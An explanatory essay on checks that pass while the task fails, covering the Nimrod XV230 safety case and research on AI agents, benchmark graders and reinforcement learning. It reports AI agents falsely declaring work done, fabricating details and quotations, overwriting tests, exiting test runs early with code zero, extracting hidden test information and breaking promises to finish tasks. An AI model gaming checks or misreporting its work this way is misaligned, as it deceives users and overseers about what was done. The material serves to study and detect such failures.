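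The sales count was flawed from the start, as a defender of the validity explanation can point out, because an unauthorized account would always have counted. The same is true of every proxy that people manage to game, since gaming exploits a gap between the proxy and the goal that already exists.

Poor validity explains why a particular broken state can pass a check in all three cases, while Goodhart's law, if it includes selection by repair, explains why so many of the broken states that actually occur are ones that pass. A stalled program that still passes its check is a failure of validity. If nearly all of an organization's remaining faults pass its checks, selection has probably played a part as well, and if its staff have a stake in the result, pressure may have caused some of those faults. Engineers need a better check to close a gap, but reducing the pressure requires managers to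 change what they reward and when they count a repair as finished.

### Surrogation

Validity and selection don't explain why someone reading the check, who knows that a running process can be stuck, would still treat "running" as "working". In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this kind of mistake *surrogation*. Managers who make it act as though a measure were the thing it measures. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may come to treat a customer survey score as satisfaction itself.

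They explain this as *attribute substitution*, an idea from the psychology of judgment. A person who faces a hard question may answer an easier, related one without noticing the switch. Someone in a computer room can't easily answer "Are the alarms working?" but can answer "Are all the processes running?" by looking at a screen.

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated (treated a measure as if it were the strategy it stood for) most when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less when it depended on several. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive and when maximizing the measure cost the managers money, so it was not just a way of earning more. In later experiments, Tayler and other researchers found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation, even when that measure counts no more toward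 their pay than other measures.

The experiments were about business strategy, so applying them to engineers and health checks is an inference. If it holds, a green status light would be enough to cause part of the problem, even with no reward and no change in the system. The result on multiple measures also suggests that a screen showing several different signs of health would mislead people less than one showing a single overall status, but the experiments tested how people were paid, not how many indicators they saw.

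### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

A document can be a proxy, just as a green light can. On September 2, 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to lead an inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

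From 2002, British rules required a *safety case* for every military aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, defines this in its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The purpose of a safety case is to find the dangers and deal with them, but it is easier to see whether the document is finished than whether that has been done.

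For the Nimrod, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, H73, was in both groups. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team also signed it off, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

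Parts of the document were simply false, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual describes:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and putting out fires protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was partly in poor condition |
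| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | In 1988, couplings were leaking about 30 times a year |

Visiting the aircraft or talking to its crew would have exposed most of these errors. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod did not help write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that very few of them knew it existed. The formal handover took place during a PowerPoint session.

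All the explanations apply to some part of this story. A signature showed only that a document was complete, as it would have for any aircraft, so it was poor evidence of safety from the start. There was also pressure, because the rules required a safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that firms tended to write them for compliance and to give the answer the customer wanted. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. A collapse in the signature's value as evidence is harder to show, because the requirement was only a few years old and there was no earlier period in which a signed Nimrod safety case had been good evidence that the aircraft was safe.

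Surrogation fits the reaction of the people who received the document. Haddon-Cave describes a culture of "paper safety" in which safety cases gave their readers a false sense of security. Most of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the work as writing down what they already knew. Audits didn't correct this because auditors tended to examine how people had produced the safety cases rather than their substance.

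Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for crews and maintainers. It also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's manual has kept the old name, and it warns that a safety case report can exist without a safety case.

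## How often do AI agents pass the check and fail the task?

When an AI agent reports that it has finished a task, its user, like the reader of a signed safety case, can see the report but can't easily judge the quality of the work behind it. Developers therefore also use a *grader*, a program or model that determines whether an agent's output counts as a success. All the usual kinds of evidence, including the grader's result, are incomplete.

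| Evidence of success | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|
| The agent states that it is done | Whether it did the work or looked at the result |
| The agent's code passes tests | How the code behaves on other inputs, and whether people can maintain it |
| The final state, such as a database, matches the expected one | What the agent did on the way, and what it told the user |
| Another AI model approves the work | Whatever that model overlooks or never receives |

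Researchers measure false passes by comparing the results of these checks with a stricter standard, such as exact measurement or expert review. The rates they find depend on both the agents and the standard.

### The agent's own statement

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy, 2026) tested agents' statements on 13 computer-aided design (CAD) tasks. In eleven, the agent had to design a mechanical part, such as a washer or a flange with a ring of bolt holes, from a written description. In the other two, it had to change an existing design. The agent wrote a short program that CAD software used to build a three-dimensional part. The grader then measured the part and compared features such as hole positions and volume with the description, allowing a published tolerance for each.

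A wrong part can look right on the screen. The study counts a silent failure when the software builds a valid part, the agent reports that it is done, and at least one check fails. Four models from three companies attempted every task three times in each of three conditions:

- In a *single attempt*, the agent wrote its program once and never saw the part.
- With *measurements*, the researchers' software built each version and returned its dimensions, but not the targets or a verdict. It accepted "done" only after the agent had received the measurements of its final version.
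- With a *checker*, the same model played planner, programmer and checker. The checker received the measurements and decided whether the part was finished.

| Out of 156 attempts | Single attempt | Measurements | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part correct | 100 (64.1%) | 121 (77.6%) | 96 (61.5%) |
| Reported as done | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Share of those reports that were right | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
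| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Failed attempts reported as done | 55 of 56 | 5 of 35 | 4 of 60 |

The last row gives the false-pass rate of the agent's statement that it was done. In single attempts the rate was 98%, so the statement was almost no evidence of success. In 33 of those 55 cases the program produced no valid part, which a user would soon notice, and the other 22 were the silent failures.

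The checker approved 4 of the 60 failed attempts. That rate makes it look better than it is, because 53 of the 60 produced no valid part. The checker approved four of the seven parts that were valid but wrong, and it held back 11 correct parts.

The rule about when an agent could finish seems to have mattered more than the measurements. The researchers repeated the second condition with the same measurements but let agents declare a new version "done" before seeing its measurements. Only 64.1% of the parts were correct, the same share as in single attempts, and the accuracy of "done" reports fell from 96.0% to 67.6%. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, though that difference alone could be chance (p = 0.056). One model had slightly fewer silent failures under the looser rule.

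Measurements don't help if the agent disregards them. One agent designed a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole should have run through all 30 millimeters but stopped at 15. The software reported the hole's length. In its last message, the agent noted that this was half of what the description required, but still ended with "done".

More capable models made fewer silent errors. In single attempts, 37% of the valid parts that DeepSeek V3.2 reported as done were wrong, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But 13 tasks are too few to estimate a rate for design work in general. The 95% interval around the 14.1% rate runs from 5.8% to 24.4%, and two of the tasks account for 19 of the 31 silent failures.

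### Grading the same work again

The researchers' grader was itself a check, and its first version gave false passes. One agent designed a plate 8 millimeters thick with four holes that should have gone through it but were only 5 millimeters deep. The plate passed because that version did not check hole depth.

After an engineering review of their own tasks, the researchers made the checks stricter. The new version tests the length of every hole and shaft section, the position of each bolt hole, the center of mass and the volume. They then regraded 519 stored attempts, including some from earlier runs that the table above leaves out. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The first checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in the stored attempts, more than a third.

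A stricter grader can also reject good work. To test for this, a mechanical engineer judged 81 of the parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The engineer was a co-author but had written neither the tasks nor the grader. The engineer and the grader disagreed 14 times, and ten of those disagreements concerned an L-shaped bracket whose description could be read two ways. On the other tasks, the engineer approved four parts that the grader had failed, three of which had been counted as silent failures. Accepting the engineer's verdict on those three lowers the silent-failure rate from 14.1% to 12.8% for single attempts and from 3.2% to 2.6% with measurements.

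The results also depend little on how strict the tolerances were. With every tolerance four times as wide, 15 of the 22 silent failures in single attempts remained. Most of these parts had gross errors, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place.

### Right results from a faulty procedure

The finished part in the CAD study was wrong, but an agent can also reach the right final state by breaking rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. They studied τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, must follow a company's written policy and changes records in a database. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends up as expected.

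Suppose an agent correctly cancels a flight but tells the customer to expect a $300 refund when the policy allows $200. The database is right, so the task can count as a success even though the agent misled the customer.

Cao and colleagues counted a success as corrupt if the agent did any of the following:

- took an action that the policy forbids
- misstated the policy
- misreported data, such as a price
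- claimed to have done something it had not done
- ignored the customer's stated wishes
- left a direct question unanswered

GPT-5 judged the conversations, including its own.

| Model and task area | Success by the benchmark | Success without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
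| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter count also changes the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi by the benchmark's measure but falls behind once violations count. GPT-5 often failed by agreeing to do something and never issuing the command, while Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details.

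The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They did not read the rest in the same way, so any violations the judge missed would raise the figures. But the count treats all violations alike, so a slightly wrong statement about policy disqualifies a success just as a forbidden refund does.

Engineers at the chipmaker Infineon found a more extreme case while choosing models for a service that extracts values from technical datasheets for electronic components. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe a model that gave the right values and made up quotations from the datasheet without ever opening it.

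This happened because the server enforced a schema from the first token of the model's output, which blocked the token that begins a tool request. The model couldn't request the document, so it filled in the form without it. Its answers passed a check against the datasheet, and only a log of the agent's tool use revealed the problem.

Ye and Lin then built a detector that reads this log and flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet or never used the search or table tools that would let it recheck a value. They tested it on 50 planted failures, two for each of 25 values. They withheld the navigation tools in one run and the checking tools in the other, and set the answer to a correct one in both. Scoring the answers alone flagged none of the 50 failures, while the detector flagged all of them.

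Both results follow from how the researchers planted the failures. They made the answers correct and left out the tool use that the detector looks for. Ye and Lin themselves call the detector's perfect recall "by construction". It is more informative that the detector flagged none of the 207 ordinary runs. But those runs cover only the same 25 values, so the detector could still raise false alarms on up to about 11% of values.

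The detector can't identify an agent that uses its tools but reads the wrong datasheet. In another 100 runs, the researchers set the tools to run normally but return either nothing or text from a different component's datasheet. The agents answered in only eight runs, and every answer was wrong. Six of the eight answers accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said, and the tool logs from those runs looked normal.

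### When a right answer is enough

A user can reasonably not care how an agent found a correct answer when the answer is all they receive and someone can check it independently. An engineer who needs one value and will compare it with the datasheet loses nothing if the model recalled it from memory. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line.

The reply is weaker when the agent's work has effects that the final check doesn't cover. For example, a customer who is told the wrong refund policy may make plans based on it, even if the database is correct.

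The check is also unreliable when a correct answer today is used as evidence that later answers will be correct. Ye and Lin could score the model because they already had the correct values, but a company uses such a service because it doesn't have them yet. A model that answers from memory may do well on common components and fail on a rare or revised one. For that reason, Ye and Lin included a discontinued current sensor that was unlikely to appear much in training data.

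Logging tool use does not by itself make answers more accurate. Sending the whole datasheet to the model in a single call gave the same verdict as the tool-using agent in 68 of 75 cases, and Ye and Lin recommend this simpler method whenever the document fits in one call. The simpler method leaves no tool log to inspect, so users have to check the answers themselves.

### The score of an agent that does nothing

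A benchmark's grader can be wrong often enough to make its scores misleading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used AI agent benchmarks. In seven, a pass did not reliably show that the agent had completed the task. Flawed tasks also appeared in seven, such as ones an agent could pass without the ability being tested.

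An agent that returned only empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asked for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The right outcome in those tasks was an unchanged database, so the check couldn't distinguish an agent that correctly refused the request from one that did nothing. Similarly, silence from FirstEnergy's alarm program could mean either that there was nothing to report or that the program had stopped working.

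The same researchers found flaws of other kinds:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the files containing the tests | A score of 100% was possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 percentage points too high |
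| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | An attack counted as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if it never ran | Scores about 32.5 percentage points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites had changed, so the checks looked for parts of pages that no longer existed | One agent's score on browser tasks 28 percentage points too low |

The OSWorld flaw caused false alarms, while the others allowed false passes. The researchers used CVE-Bench, which was not one of the ten benchmarks, to show how benchmark developers could find and repair such errors with the checklist.

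Rodrigues and colleagues have since designed their CAD tasks to follow that checklist, and *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. In that benchmark, a second agent computes each score on data that the first can't reach, and a third reviews the first agent's work for attempts to game the evaluation. The benchmark's developers also closed several shortcuts that a pilot study had exposed.

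### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, was for some time the standard test of AI programming. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its change passes if it satisfies tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after software engineers removed problems with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

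OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. One was that its tests rejected correct work. Reviewers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the tests required a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned. At least 16% of the benchmark was therefore faulty, even if every unaudited problem was sound.

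The other reason was *contamination*, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. The code may well work, but the pass doesn't show that the model could solve a similar problem that wasn't in its training data.

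The audit was poorly suited to finding false passes because it examined problems that a model had tended to fail. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for false passes and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

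OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

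### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Tests show whether code behaves as expected on chosen inputs. A project's maintainers also have to read the code, change it later and make sure it doesn't disrupt anything else. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written each one.

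They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and this time approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%. For example, if the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, METR recorded 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

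Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke something else, but others worked and were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The false-pass rate for working code is therefore not the same as the 50% rejection rate. A working but untidy change counts as a false pass if the job was to produce a change that the project could adopt, but not if the job was to repair a bug.

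The agents also had only one try, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode that grades solutions by the maintainers' standard (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers write the tasks and list the requirements for each. They mark a requirement as a *blocker* if they would reject a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

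Some blockers would not show up in a test of the output. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The screen output was the same, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. The grader also takes any tests the agent wrote and runs them on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. This exposes tests that would pass whether or not the agent had fixed anything.

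Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user reported it in only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

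A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would accept. They don't give a false-pass rate for tests either, because solutions that fail the tests score zero too. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info".

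### Models as judges

FrontierCode uses a language model to judge qualities such as readability, which ordinary tests can't measure. Model judges are cheap and can read any kind of answer, but they also give false passes. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that near-empty answers could pass. Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites. Some of its tasks have no valid answer, and the model judge marked empty replies to those tasks as correct, so an agent could pass them without visiting a page.

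Later judges had more information. In the study of corrupt success, GPT-5 had the company's policy, the expected outcome and the full conversation, and most of the violations it reported were real. The CAD study cites less encouraging work by Advani on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In some of the benchmark's task areas, false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of all failures. Advani used a score called AUROC to measure how well model judges could detect these claims. It is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, but no judge scored above 0.65.

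The two results are compatible because a judge can be right about nearly everything it flags and still overlook many failures, especially if failures are common. In Mistral's airline conversations, about 78% of the successes were corrupt, so a judge that flagged successes at random would have been right about 78% of the time.

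## What happens when an AI model is trained to pass the check?

A false pass on a benchmark misleads people about what an AI model can do. A false pass during training also changes the model, because training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. If a shortcut passes the check, the model can learn to use it more often, even though nobody meant to teach it.

### How a grader shapes a model

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the methods that scored well more likely. For programming tasks, the process works roughly like this:

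1. The model writes several attempts at the same task.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. It might run tests on the code and award 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.
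4. The cycle repeats with other tasks.

The training algorithm receives the score but not the reason for it. If one attempt solves the task and another makes the tests pass without solving it, both earn a 1 and the algorithm reinforces them equally. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a mathematical study of how selection shapes AI agents, builds this into its model, which includes how often each action earns a reward in each situation but not who judges the action or by what criteria. The study notes that selection continues after training, for example when a customer gives the next job to the copy of an agent that completed the last one.

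*Reward hacking* means earning a high score from a grader without doing the task it is meant to check. In one shortcut from Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, the model's code ends the test run early with exit code zero. This works because the code runs inside the test program, and a grader that checks only the exit code records a success. Some Debian packages also passed without running a test, but those false passes didn't make later ones more likely, whereas in training they do.

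Models can find such loopholes without being told to look for them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four games, each with a built-in flaw. In one game the flaw was a proxy metric, and in another the model evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the flaws.

### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes. In the other 99%, it tries to solve the task and succeeds one time in ten. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 pass by the shortcut and 990 by solving the task, so the shortcut accounts for 9.2% of the 1,090 rewarded attempts.

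Now assume a simple update rule in which the model uses each method in proportion to its share of the previous round's rewarded attempts.

| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 55.2% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 0.1% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it climb from 11% to 99%, while the share of attempts that solved the task fell from 10% to almost nothing.

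In general, if the shortcut passes at rate *s* and honest attempts pass at rate *h*, each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by *s*/*h*, which is 10 here. Real training algorithms take much smaller steps, so the same change would take many more rounds.

The model may also get better at the task as it trains. If the success rate of honest attempts doubles each round, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, and then reaches 100%, the shortcut levels off at about 61% of attempts. It stays there because both methods now always pass, so training no longer favors either one. The share may be higher, since a model that makes fewer honest attempts gets less practice at them.

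How often the model tries a shortcut at the start of training also matters, because a shortcut it never tries can't earn a reward. If the model uses the shortcut in one attempt out of 10,000, a round of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including it. Once the shortcut turns up and is rewarded, the model starts to use it more often. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer": the strategies a model happens to explore early can determine which solution it learns.

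Some evidence suggests that real training behaves this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviors spread, using their frequency before reinforcement learning and their advantage under the reward. Together, these predicted the spread better than starting frequency alone. The report also derives an equation in which the reward rises in proportion to how much scores vary among attempts at the same task, and stops rising when all the attempts score the same. The researchers fitted the equation's one constant on a single training run. Across 318 runs, its predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

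### Catching models in the act

A pass usually doesn't show how the model got it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) solved this problem by changing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that rounds 2.5 up to 3, while a test requires 2. A model that follows the instructions fails, so every pass means the model took a shortcut. The leading models of 2025 frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more.

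The benchmark measures what models do when honest work can't succeed, and they may cheat less when it can. But impossible tasks also occur by accident. OpenAI audited programming benchmarks and found many tests that rejected correct work. If a developer trains a model on a task with such a test, every rewarded attempt is either a shortcut or a lucky guess at what the test accepts.

Newer models still cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR's evaluation was a different test from *ImpossibleBench*, so the two results don't show a trend, and the detected rate also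 depends on how well evaluators look for cheating.

Reward hacking can affect behavior outside the tasks where the model learned it. Højmark and colleagues say that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, citing the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues among other evidence. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. If they are right, a faulty exit-code check in a training environment can do harm well beyond programming.

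One countermeasure is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer keeps the same grader but tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model may still learn the shortcut, but using it no longer means defying the instructions, so training is less likely to teach a general habit of defiance. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behavior in new situations.

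### Does the model follow the task or the grader?

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. An AI player of a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. Reward-seeking also happens without reward hacking. A model may notice that it could rig the tests, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and write honest code instead.

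That second model is hard to tell from one that simply wants to do the task, since both produce the same code whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as blog posts and internal memos, describing an invented world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader favors single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favors double ones.
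2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, which did not state either preference, and compared the results.

If the copies follow the grader's supposed taste in both worlds, the model is sensitive to the grader. The second authority was added because early experiments described only one, and models treated the grader's preferences as evidence of what users liked. A model that responded to users' preferences would therefore also have moved toward the grader's.

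The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favored the grader before that training.

Working with OpenAI, they then applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of one training run. The run was meant to build capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less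 likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

The researchers also tested honesty, since quotation marks are harmless. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but then turned out to need the tool to finish. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
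|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted in both worlds, against the wishes of the company that built it. It broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so it had already been acting as though finishing was what counted. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

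The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. When choosing between two ways of building a list in code, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, o3. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Differences in the models or in the amount of training might explain the disagreement, or the o3 run may have been unusual. Reinforcement learning can evidently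 produce a model that follows its grader, but it doesn't always.

### When should reward-seeking spread?

When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers often train it on a wider variety of tasks. If it has learned a trick that works on one kind of test, training on tasks where the trick fails should make the model less likely to use it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that predicts its graders correctly scores well on the new tasks too.

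*Physics of RL* goes further and suggests that more varied training could make reward-seeking more likely. Its mathematical model, much like the toy calculation above, has a reward-seeking approach compete with a separate skill for each training environment. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 attempts. With one environment, all 1,000 can improve the skill for that environment. With 100 environments, each skill gets ten attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

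The result depends mainly on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average from the start, that it carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do, and that practice at one approach doesn't help the other. The post calls the last assumption unrealistic. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favor the general problem-solving skills that developers want, and the toy model can't show whether it would favor those or reward-seeking.

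Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on language models in several training setups.

Whether future models will seek reward is an open question. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favor equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One reason is that inoculation prompting can let a well-behaved model score nearly as high as one that seeks reward.

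### Does training teach models to write code that hides its failures?

A trained model may also write programs that give false passes. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, suggests that AI models tend to write code that fails quietly, and proposes the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" to explain why. If a program crashes, people rate it badly or it fails a simple test. It often does better if it catches the error and returns something, even something wrong. Over many rounds of training, this could teach models to suppress errors.

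Suppose a model writes a program to save a customer's order, and the grader checks only that the program exits with code zero. The test environment has no database, so saving fails. A program that lets the error through crashes and scores 0, while one that catches the error and returns "ok" scores 1. A grader that also checked whether the order had been saved would score both programs 0, and one that required an error message when the database was missing would reward the program that lets the error through. The hypothesis therefore depends on how graders treat failures, which may differ between companies.

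Parris measured finished code. A scanner with fixed rules searched 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people for suspicious patterns, such as code that catches every kind of error and carries on. The two groups matched in programming language and file size.

| | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
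| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Failures on error handling | 263 | 185 |
| Failures on unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The AI-attributed files had 1.8 times as many serious findings per file as the human files, with the clearest gap in error handling. The groups were about even on several other checks, and the human files did worse on background tasks. A few files can skew these figures. In a smaller pilot, a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in the human TypeScript code, and there was no difference between the groups in Python.

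The scanner also can't tell whether a pattern is a mistake, because catching an error and continuing is sometimes the right design. And none of the measurements involve training. They show a difference between two sets of files, which could have other causes:

- **Imitation.** Models learn to program from human code, which contains the same patterns at more than half the AI rate. Copying average human code would produce equal rates, but a model might copy tutorials or older projects that catch more errors than most.
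- **Different work.** Agents may get more tasks that need error handling, such as connecting to outside services. The comparison didn't match files by purpose.
- **Instructions.** Users, or the companies that build coding agents, may ask for programs that don't crash.

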